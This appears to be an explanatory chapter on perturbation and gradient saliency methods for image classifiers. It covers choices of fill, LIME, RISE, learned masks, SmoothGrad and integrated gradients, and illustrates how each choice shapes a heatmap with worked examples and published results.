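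Agarwal and Nguyen give an example of the problem infill is meant to solve. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out segments of the background instead, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. A large part of this second fall is probably due to the strange grey shapes, so it is weak evidence that the background matters more than the car.

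They also cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and counted how often Inception-v3 still classified the species correctly.

| What fills the bird's outline | Still correct |
|---|---|
| The bird itself | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Accuracy falls both when information is removed and when the image becomes strange, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Noise therefore may not remove the most information, even though it gives the lowest accuracy. The inpainted pictures look like ordinary landscapes, so their low accuracy is better evidence that the bird is gone. The remaining 8.9% is well above chance, perhaps because the scenery helps identify some species.

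Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling in removed pixels on 1,971 photographs. Heatmaps made with their strongest inpainting network had the smallest share outside the box around the labelled object. This does not test whether a heatmap shows what the classifier relied on, because a classifier that recognises ducks partly by the water should have a heatmap that extends outside the box.

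The quality of the inpainting network matters a great deal. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared three fills inside LIME, using FID to measure how far 50,000 altered images were from 10,000 real ones. Flat segment colours scored 30.5. DeepFill, the older inpainting network that Agarwal and Nguyen used, did worse at 56.5, while LaMa, a newer one, scored 6.7. FID doesn't measure whether a fill removes the original content, so a fill that restored the original image perfectly would score zero.

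Lindl and colleagues also show a photograph of a sticking plaster in which none of eight simple fills, including black and several averages and medians, marks the plaster as the most important segment. Their own method, which fills the gaps with LaMa and can also widen the mask, does. This is a single photograph that they selected, but it shows that trying more flat colours doesn't always help.

### When infill restores the cue

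Lindl and colleagues added the option of a wider mask because LaMa can reconstruct the object that the mask was meant to remove. Segment boundaries rarely follow an object exactly and often leave a thin rim of it unmasked. In one of their examples, the mask covered most of three rose hips, and LaMa redrew them from the edges left visible. Expanding the mask hid the edges, and LaMa then filled the gap with background.

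Picard and colleagues raise a problem that a wider mask can't fix. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting network will fill a gap with snow whether the missing pixels showed snow or the dog.

Here is an invented example of how this affects a heatmap. The "husky" score is 4 times the fraction of the image that is snow. Snow covers 60% of the photograph and the dog covers the other 40%, so the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

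| Region replaced | Drop with grey | Drop with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2.4 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | −1.6 |

The grey fill gives the right answer for this network, which uses only the snow. Infill gives the snow no importance and makes the dog count against "husky". An attentive reader might find the dog's negative value suspicious, but the snow does not show up in the heatmap.

This follows from Chang and colleagues' formula, which measures what a region adds to what its surroundings already imply. A patch of snow surrounded by snow adds nothing. This is reasonable to measure, but it is different from what the network uses. People often make heatmaps to catch a network that relies on the background, and infill on its own is a poor choice for that purpose.

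Infill also works better for replacing an object than for replacing its background. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill could replace a bird with plausible background, but when they used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. A researcher who keeps the object and removes everything else should check the filled images before trusting the heatmap.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill that doesn't depend on the photograph at all. They use MACO, the method that fixes an image's frequencies and optimises only the phases $\varphi$, to search for an image that produces as little response as possible in the network's second-to-last layer:

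$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of that layer. The resulting pattern differs from network to network, and it offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the simple fills did. It destroys the content of a region and can't restore the snow. It does add its own texture and a border, and a pattern that produces almost no response as a whole image may still produce one as a patch in a photograph.

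A quick test for any fill that doesn't depend on the photograph is to run the network on an image made only of that fill. If the network confidently classifies the image, the fill is a poor way to represent the absence of content. Picard and colleagues tested eight fills this way and found that ResNet50 classified several of them with high confidence.

### When each fill is defensible

The safest practice is to use two fills that fail in different ways and to publish the exact settings of both. If covering the snow with grey changes the network's output but replacing it with infill does not, either the grey patch itself caused the change or the infill restored the cue. Replacing the snow with grass from several other photographs can help to distinguish these explanations.

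| Fill | Defensible when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The network trained with black patches, or black really means "no signal" and a second fill agrees | The object is dark, or the image has thermal or near-infrared bands |
| Average colour or grey | A quick first heatmap is enough and a second colour gives a similar one | The region is close to that colour, or the mask follows the object's outline |
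| Noise | The heatmap averages many draws | The network is sensitive to fine texture |
| Blur | The question is about fine detail, such as lettering or fur | Colour or coarse shape may be the cue |
| Local average | The region is small and differs from its surroundings | The region lies inside a large, even object |
| Shuffling | The question is whether arrangement matters apart from colour | The region has little variation |
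| Patches from other photographs | There is a specific alternative to test, with several donors | There is only one random donor |
| Dropping tokens | The network is a transformer and the regions fit its patches | The mask needs intermediate values or fine outlines |
| Generative infill | The question is what an object adds to its surroundings, and the filled images look right | The network may rely on the background, or the inpainting network never trained on such images |
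| Low-response pattern | The researcher can optimise a pattern for the network and has checked it as a patch | The heatmaps have to be comparable across networks |

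## Choosing which pixels to perturb

The researcher has to choose which pixels to remove together, as well as what to fill them with. Removing one pixel of a photograph hardly ever changes the output, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The usual options are to slide a window across the image, divide the image into segments, draw masks at random, or use an optimiser to search for a mask.

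In an invented example, a photograph shows two goldfish in plain water. The network's "goldfish" output is 0.9 when both fish are visible, 0.8 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The water has no effect. The four methods give different values for the importance of the fish on the left.

### Sliding windows

The sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus has two settings, its width of $p$ pixels and its stride of $s$ pixels, the distance it moves between runs. To make a heatmap, the researcher assigns each drop in the output to the centre of the square that caused it and interpolates between the centres.

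On an image $d$ pixels wide, this takes

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{d-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

runs of the network, plus one for the untouched image.

| Window on a 224-pixel image | Stride | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, no overlap | 32 | 49 |
| 32 pixels, half overlap | 16 | 169 |
| 64 pixels | 8 | 441 |
| 8 pixels, half overlap | 4 | 3,025 |
| 29 pixels | 3 | 4,356 |

Covering one of the two goldfish lowers the output by only 0.1, because the other is still visible. The heatmap therefore makes each fish look almost irrelevant, unless the window is big enough to cover both. The same happens whenever an image contains two pieces of evidence and either one is enough for the network's output.

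The size of the window also affects how large an object looks in the heatmap. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black image and tried windows from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels across, windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because they hid too little of it. When the ball was 19 pixels across, the marked area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball. This happens because a 53-pixel window covers the whole ball at 53 − 19 + 1 = 35 positions in each direction, so the area of full effect is 35 pixels wide.

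Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant feature is, so one window size isn't enough. Even changing the window size by one pixel had some effect. Heatmaps made with windows of 52, 53 and 54 pixels looked nearly identical, but their scores for locating the main object varied by about 10% on ordinary networks.

The heatmap also depends on which unit the researcher records. Zeiler and Fergus found that, for one photograph of a car, the most active channel in a late layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

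### Superpixels and a fitted linear model

A square window usually cuts across objects. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses superpixels instead, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A common way to make them is SLIC, an algorithm that assigns each pixel to the nearest of several centres, counting both position and colour, then moves the centres and repeats. LIME then takes these steps:

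1. Hide a random set of superpixels and run the network on the result.
2. Repeat this, typically 1,000 times, and record for each altered image $x_i$ which superpixels were visible ($z_{ik} = 1$) and which were hidden ($z_{ik} = 0$).
3. Give each altered image a weight $\pi_i$ that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs and use its coefficients $w_k$ as the heatmap.

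$$\min_{w} \sum_i \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_k w_k z_{ik} \Big)^2, \qquad \pi_i = e^{-D(x,\,x_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is a distance between images and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select the most useful superpixels (ten in their image example) and fit coefficients only for those.

Suppose each goldfish is one superpixel and all altered images have equal weight. The left fish adds 0.1 when the right fish is visible and 0.8 when the right fish is hidden, so its coefficient is the average, 0.45. If the weights are instead 1 for the image with no fish hidden, 0.5 for each image with one hidden and 0.1 for the image with both hidden, the coefficient falls to 0.24. If the image with both hidden has zero weight, the coefficient is 0.1, the same as for a sliding window. The weights depend on $\sigma$, so a setting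 that few readers of a heatmap ever see can change the importance of a fish more than fourfold.

LIME cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a choice that cannot be explained by which superpixels are visible or hidden. They also warn that a linear model may fit poorly, and suggest measuring the fit on the altered images and reporting it.

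"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights samples by their similarity to the original image. But when Bansal and colleagues tested it on 1,735 photographs, changing only the random seed often changed the heatmap, as did using 1,000 samples instead of 500. Even so, one of their similarity measures, which compares the directions of edges, stayed high. They attribute this to the superpixels, which impose the same outlines on every heatmap of a photograph. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike even when their values differ.

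### Random masks averaged by score

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, also hide random parts of the image but fit no model. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each one to 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, so that the mask fades between cells.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
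4. Multiply the image by the mask and record the network's output.
5. Repeat with 8,000 masks for ResNet50, or 4,000 for the older network VGG16, and average the masks, weighted by the outputs.

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

$N$ is the number of masks, $M_i(u)$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $u$, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, 0.5 by default. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes $S(u)$ more simply as the average output over the masks that keep pixel $u$, ignoring the masks' smooth edges.

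The coarse grid avoids two problems. Switching pixels on and off independently can produce the kind of fine pattern that distorts a network's output, and it leaves far too many possible masks to sample well. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the weights are secret. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

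In the goldfish photograph, the left fish scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, the average output when it is visible. The water scores 0.625, the average over all masks. An irrelevant region therefore doesn't score zero, and only the differences between regions are informative. If software stretches the map's values across the full colour range, the reader can't see how small those differences are.

The share of the image that each mask keeps has a large effect on the gap between fish and water:

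| Probability of keeping a cell | Value for each fish | Value for the water | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.153 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.017 |

Keeping less isn't always better. If the output were 0.9 with both fish visible and 0 otherwise, the gap would be 0.225 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.081 at 0.1, since few masks would show both. Keeping less also takes the images further from anything the network trained on.

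The formula itself adds noise. It divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, 4,000 by default, but the actual number varies by chance, typically by about 45. Suppose the output is 0.9 for every masked image, so that no region matters. A pixel that 4,045 masks keep gets 0.910, and one that 3,955 masks keep gets 0.890, so the map shows differences between pixels that matter equally little. Dividing by the actual number for each pixel would give 0.9 everywhere.

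### How often RISE maps settle

Two runs of RISE with different random masks should give nearly the same map if $N$ is large enough. Petsiuk and colleagues took the small spread between three runs as evidence of robustness. With VGG16, the highest point of the map fell on the labelled object 87.3% of the time, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. But this figure is an average over thousands of photographs, so it can stay constant while individual maps change.

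In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) tested whether repeated runs of RISE produce similar maps for an individual photograph. They ran it three times on each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and up to 32,768 masks per run, about four times the default. They counted a photograph as converged if its maps ended up within a distance of 2,000 of each other, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Only 389 of the 1,000 photographs converged.

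That count depends on the threshold, which Brunke and colleagues set at the peak of the distribution of distances and confirmed by looking at the maps. A distance of 2,000 over 50,176 pixels means a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, or 3.5% of the range if the maps run from 0 to 255. Fewer photographs would have passed with the default of 8,000 masks, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, $N$, and the distances would have been about twice as large.

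One of the photographs that failed showed several goldfish. The three maps still disagreed after 32,768 masks when half of each image was kept. They converged when a tenth was kept, though only close to the limit. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish was nearly always visible in the half-covered images, so the output was high for every mask. The invented example behaves the same way, and the noise from the mask counts is also worst when the output is constantly high.

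Maps that converged still depended on the settings. Finer grids gave separate peaks for separate objects where coarse grids gave one broad area, but their effect on convergence was inconsistent. Going from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 cells increased the disagreement between runs for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers and reduced it for one of pugs. Changing the fill also made the map highlight more of the people in a group photograph, and moved the emphasis in a photograph of a bird from the left wing to the feet.

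The evidence Brunke and colleagues present doesn't justify their conclusion that nobody should use the current perturbation methods in practice. Using more masks reduces the random error, and the repeated runs show whether it is small enough. The dependence on the fill is harder to fix, because more masks make each fill's map more precise but don't remove the differences between fills. However, Brunke and colleagues illustrate this dependence with four photographs and don't measure how often it occurs.

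### Learned masks

An optimiser can search for the mask directly if it has access to the network's gradients. Fong and Vedaldi define two versions of the search. As before, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel, $x'(m)$ is the altered image and $f_c$ is the output for class $c$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & \min_m \; \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(x'(m)\big) \\
\text{preservation:}\quad & \min_m \; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c\big(x'(m)\big)
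\end{aligned}
$$

Deletion looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the output. Preservation looks for the smallest region that is enough to maintain it.

Suppose each goldfish covers 10% of the photograph, and $\lambda = 2$ multiplies the fraction of the image removed (for deletion) or kept (for preservation). The best mask is the one with the lowest loss. For deletion, the loss is 0.9 for removing nothing, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 for removing one fish, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for removing both, so the best mask removes both. For preservation, the loss is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 for keeping both fish and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for keeping one, so the best mask keeps only one. Both answers are correct, so a caption should say which version was used. With $\lambda = 5$, the deletion loss for removing both fish rises to 1.0, so the best deletion mask removes nothing.

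### Why the optimiser finds artefacts

A mask of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and each can move its pixel any part of the way from the original value to the baseline value, so the optimiser can use the mask to draw. If a patch of clear sky has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is mid-grey (0.5), the mask can darken any sky pixel by up to 0.3, which is enough to draw lines and shapes that were never in the photograph. A baseline of random noise allows even more contrast. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, its brightness in the sky is also about 0.8, so the sky stays blank whatever the mask values are.

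The objective rewards such drawings because hiding a large object incurs a large area penalty, while a thin pattern that happens to confuse the network incurs a small one. The same weakness fills unregularised synthesised images with noise. Blur protects against these drawings only where the photograph is smooth. Around real edges, the blurred copy differs from the original, which gives the optimiser some contrast to use. A single mask that Fong and Vedaldi optimised for constant, noise and blur fills together contained elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup.

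Their remedies restrict what the mask can draw:

| Remedy | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation penalty on the mask | Weight 0.01, differences raised to the power 3 | Favours gradual edges |
| Coarse mask | 28 by 28 cells, enlarged 8 times and then blurred with a width of 5 pixels | Leaves 784 values to choose instead of 50,176 |
| Jitter | Random shift of 0 to 3 pixels at each step | Removes patterns that depend on exact position |
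| Blur as the fill | Width of 10 pixels | Reduces the available contrast |

The power of 3 penalises sharp edges more than gradual ones. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels incurs a penalty of 1, while one that rises in four equal steps incurs 4 × (1/4)³, or about 0.06. With a power of 1, both penalties would be the same. Fong and Vedaldi run the optimisation for 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and an area weight $\lambda$ of 0.0001. The run that produced sharp shapes in the sky, described in the previous section, had the same penalty weights but a constant fill, so the penalties alone don't seem to be enough to prevent such shapes.

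They also tested whether the masks mark a relevant region or only exploit one fill. They smoothed the masks, turned them into plain black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three fills. The output fell quickly with each fill, even though the optimiser had used only blur. Anyone who makes a learned mask can repeat this test. A mask that works only through its fine structure should fail it, though passing doesn't show that the region is the smallest possible.

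A mask can also help researchers find something to check by hand. In a photograph that the network classified as "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon rather than the jar. Blurring the spoon lowered the output more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi then looked through ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce and found that spoons seemed more common in them than jars.

Learned masks are still sensitive to their settings. When Bansal and colleagues increased the blur width from 5 to 30 pixels, ResNet-50's masks became noisier and more scattered, while those of a version trained to resist adversarial examples became smoother and more compact. The adversarially trained version's masks also settled after about 10 steps, while the ordinary network's still varied with the number of steps. This fits the explanation of artefacts, since a network with fewer adversarial weaknesses gives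 the optimiser less to exploit. The starting mask also matters. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circle in the centre of the image, which Bansal and colleagues say strongly biases the result, but random starts made the masks depend on the seed.

### Masks with a fixed area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the earlier objective because it adds up an output, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing says which is right. Their alternative fixes the area and maximises only the output:

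$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m) = a} f_c\big(x'(m)\big), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : f_c(x'(m_a)) \ge f_0\}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks and $f_0$ is the output the researcher wants to maintain. The researcher finds the best mask at each of several sizes and reports the smallest one that reaches $f_0$. Fong and colleagues call this mask an extremal perturbation.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values in ascending order and compares them with an ideal list, which has a 0 for each pixel to remove and a 1 for each pixel to keep. For four pixels and an area of one half, a mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9. The ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1, so the sum of squared differences is 0.22. This sum is given a large weight, which rises from 300 to 1,200, to push the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 and 1.

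Ordinary blurring would undo that, because a single 1 among zeros shrinks to 0.5 under weights of ¼, ½, ¼. Fong and colleagues instead scale down the neighbours' values and give each pixel the largest of those and its own value. If the neighbours' values are halved, the single 1 becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, which has soft edges but keeps its full value in the middle.

They tested areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 1,600 steps for each. This took 9,600 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with 300 for the earlier method. In 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs, the score rose steadily with the area until it reached $f_0$, which they set to the untouched image's score. In one photograph, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

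Fong and colleagues say that they have removed all tunable settings from the optimisation, but the researcher still chooses the blur, the smoothness of the masks, the list of areas and $f_0$. In the goldfish photograph, the mask must include both fish to reach an $f_0$ of 0.9, and its area is 20%. With an $f_0$ of 0.72, or 80% of the original output, one fish is enough and the area is 10%. These choices are still an improvement on a $\lambda$ of 0.0001, because readers can understand what they mean. The claim that no smaller mask would do assumes that the optimiser has found the best mask for each area, which a local search can't guarantee.

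The same search works on channels instead of pixels. For one photograph, keeping 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet was enough to maintain the class score.

### Which of these choices matter most

Papers usually compare complete methods, so when RISE beats LIME, the reason could be the grid, the number of masks, the smooth edges or the formula. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split the methods into components and recombined them into more than 300 pipelines. They tested each pipeline on 1,000 photographs and three convolutional networks, which took nearly a billion network runs.

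Four of their formulas appear in the tables below. RISE averages the output when a segment is visible. PDA (prediction difference analysis) averages the drop in output when the segment is hidden. LIME fits a linear model, here without proximity weights. SHAP fits one with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. The tables give symmetric relevance gain, a faithfulness score, as a percentage, and higher is better.

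| Regions and values | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid, one value per segment | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 7 by 7 grid, smooth values per pixel | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| SLIC superpixels, one value per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC superpixels, smooth values per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Within a row, the formulas differ by at most 1.4 points. The last row is 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than the first, depending on the formula. A researcher who wants a better heatmap will probably gain more from using superpixels and smooth edges than from changing the formula.

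The results for sampling show an even larger effect, which the paper's title leaves out:

| Altered images per heatmap | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50, each with one segment hidden | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50, random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400, random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

Hiding random combinations of segments works much better than hiding one at a time, perhaps because photographs often contain backup evidence like the second goldfish. LIME and SHAP do badly with 50 random images, probably because they estimate 49 coefficients and a constant from only 50 outputs. With 400 images, all four formulas reach about 90% of their final score.

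These are averages over many photographs, so they don't contradict Brunke and colleagues, who found that individual maps can stay unstable with far more masks. Calculating the score involves replacing pixels with an average colour, much as the heatmap methods did, and Pihlgren and Främling caution that the score may not reflect how useful a map is to people. The ranking may also differ for transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 heatmap methods, including sliding windows, RISE and LIME, on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over. Some images, such as radar images of floods, need specially shaped regions.

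*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) examines LIME's sampling more closely, but on tables instead of images. Burger explained 250 predictions of a classifier trained on census records with six features, such as age and occupation. For the reference explanations, Burger drew the altered records from real records similar to the one being explained.

| How Burger generated the altered records | Most important feature changed | Error of the linear model on real records |
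|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.0064 |
| Same method, new random draw | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Each feature shuffled separately | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling the features changed the top feature in a fifth of the cases and barely affected the fit, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The 90% for LIME's own sampler is harder to interpret, because that sampler differs from the others in several ways, including how far its samples are from the original record. None of these percentages apply to photographs, where perturbing means filling in superpixels rather than changing values such as age and occupation.

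In another of Burger's experiments, with artificial data and a similar kind of local model, the average error near the point of interest was twice that over the whole sample, because only 4.3% of the altered points fell nearby. When LIME's users report the fit on all the altered images, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, they may therefore understate the error near the original image.

### A repeat-run check

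Burger's redraw and Brunke and colleagues' three runs both show how much a map varies at random between identical runs. A change of settings matters only if it alters the map more than repeating the run does. Readers can apply this test to any heatmap method.

1. **Repeat the run.** Make three heatmaps with identical settings and different random seeds. For LIME, keep the same superpixels each time. For learned masks, start from different random masks. A sliding window involves no randomness, so shift its starting position by half a stride instead.
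2. **Compare the top regions.** Average each map over a 7 by 7 grid, or over the superpixels, and list its five highest regions. Count how many regions each pair of maps shares. With 49 regions, two unrelated maps would share about half a region on average. Sharing four or five in every pair is a reasonable, if arbitrary, standard. Rank correlation over the whole map is less useful here, because the order of the many irrelevant regions is mostly noise.
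3. **If the maps disagree, use more samples.** Four times as many masks should halve the random differences. For RISE, also divide by the actual mask totals, and try keeping less of the image if it shows several copies of the object. If the maps still disagree, don't interpret the order of the regions.
4. **If they agree, average them.** The average of three RISE maps is as precise as one map with three times as many masks, so the extra runs aren't wasted.
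5. **Change one setting at a time.** Halve and double the region size, then switch to a second fill, and compare each new map with the average. If repeated runs share five regions but two fills share only two, the fill is responsible, and more masks won't help.
6. **Publish the regions that stay in the top five throughout,** together with the seeds, the number of masks and the settings tried. If a region appears at only one window size or with only one fill, say so in the caption.

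## Gradient maps that use paths or added noise

The derivative maps of Simonyan and colleagues, also called gradient maps, score each pixel by the derivative of a class score $S_c$:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A plain gradient map is usually speckled and can miss pixels that matter. The common remedies average many gradients, either over noisy copies of the image or along a path from a baseline to the image. With either method, the researcher again has to choose a perturbation.

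### Why the plain map is speckled

Each pixel has a derivative for red, green and blue. The original method keeps the largest of the three in absolute value (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Discarding the sign is often sensible, because a dark ball on a bright background tends to get negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this example in *SmoothGrad*, and also cap the map at its 99th percentile. Without the cap, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the picture almost black.

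The derivative can change sharply between images that look identical. Smilkov and colleagues measured one pixel's derivatives along a short line from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The derivatives varied greatly, although the network classified every image on the line correctly.

Suppose a score depends on one pixel's brightness as $S(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. A brightness change of about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale, can move the derivative from −9 to 11.

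Depth probably makes this worse. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proved that in a standard deep network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After ten layers it is about 0.001. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. But the analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

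Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle in a gradient map may be accurate, because the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision. The derivative is correct for vanishingly small changes to the input, but those may be the wrong changes to study.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

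$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the ripple example, the derivative ranges from −9 to 11 without noise. Averaging over noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ narrows that range to between −5.1 and 7.1, and with $\sigma = 0.005$ the ripple disappears and the average is 1 everywhere. Too little noise therefore leaves the speckle in place. If the noise is too large, however, the map is based on images that no longer resemble the photograph.

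Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and preferred a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, though the best level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Going from 50 to 200 samples only halves the remaining random error.

Averaging gradients gives the gradient of the average score, so with enough samples SmoothGrad produces the exact gradient map of a different function, the network's mean score over noisy copies of the image. It removes speckle by measuring how the network responds around the photograph rather than at it.

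Researchers disagree about whether averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image reveals signal or only makes the map look cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients. They had no ground truth, and they say the sharpening could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that many noisy copies contain impossible pixel values, which add noise of their own. For example, half of all draws for a pure white pixel are brighter than white. The paper puts the share of this extra noise at up to 12.62%.

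Newer measurements support both sides. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six methods on six networks. SmoothGrad's maps ranked second on five networks for overlap with the outlines of objects. But SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six networks, meaning that the network's confidence recovered most slowly when pixels were restored in the order SmoothGrad ranked them. On ResNet101 it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for integrated gradients, the path method described next.

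We would expect this if averaging makes maps more plausible without making them more faithful. The result isn't conclusive, because the comparison omits the plain gradient and so can't show whether averaging helped or hurt. An insertion score also favours maps of how much each pixel contributes, whereas a gradient measures sensitivity.

### Integrated gradients

Averaging gradients over small amounts of noise doesn't help where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

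Their method, integrated gradients, adds up derivatives on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. The path is a straight line, on which every pixel moves at a constant rate:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

$$\frac{d f(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

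Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and one term per pixel on the right. Each pixel's term is its score:

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores therefore add up to the change in output between baseline and image, a property called completeness. In the levelled-off example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output.

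Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Completeness provides a built-in check on this approximation. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the run needs more steps.

The choice of baseline can completely change how credit is divided among the pixels. Consider $f = x_1 x_2$ and the image $(1, 1)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to each pixel is the value of the other pixel.

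| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From $(0, 0)$, both pixels equal $\alpha$ along the path, so each score is the integral of $\alpha$, or 0.5. (With 20 steps, the sum gives 0.525 for each pixel, an error of 5%.) From $(0, 1)$, the second pixel doesn't change, so its score is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. All three baselines have an output of zero, so the choice between them depends on the vaguer condition, that the baseline contains no signal.

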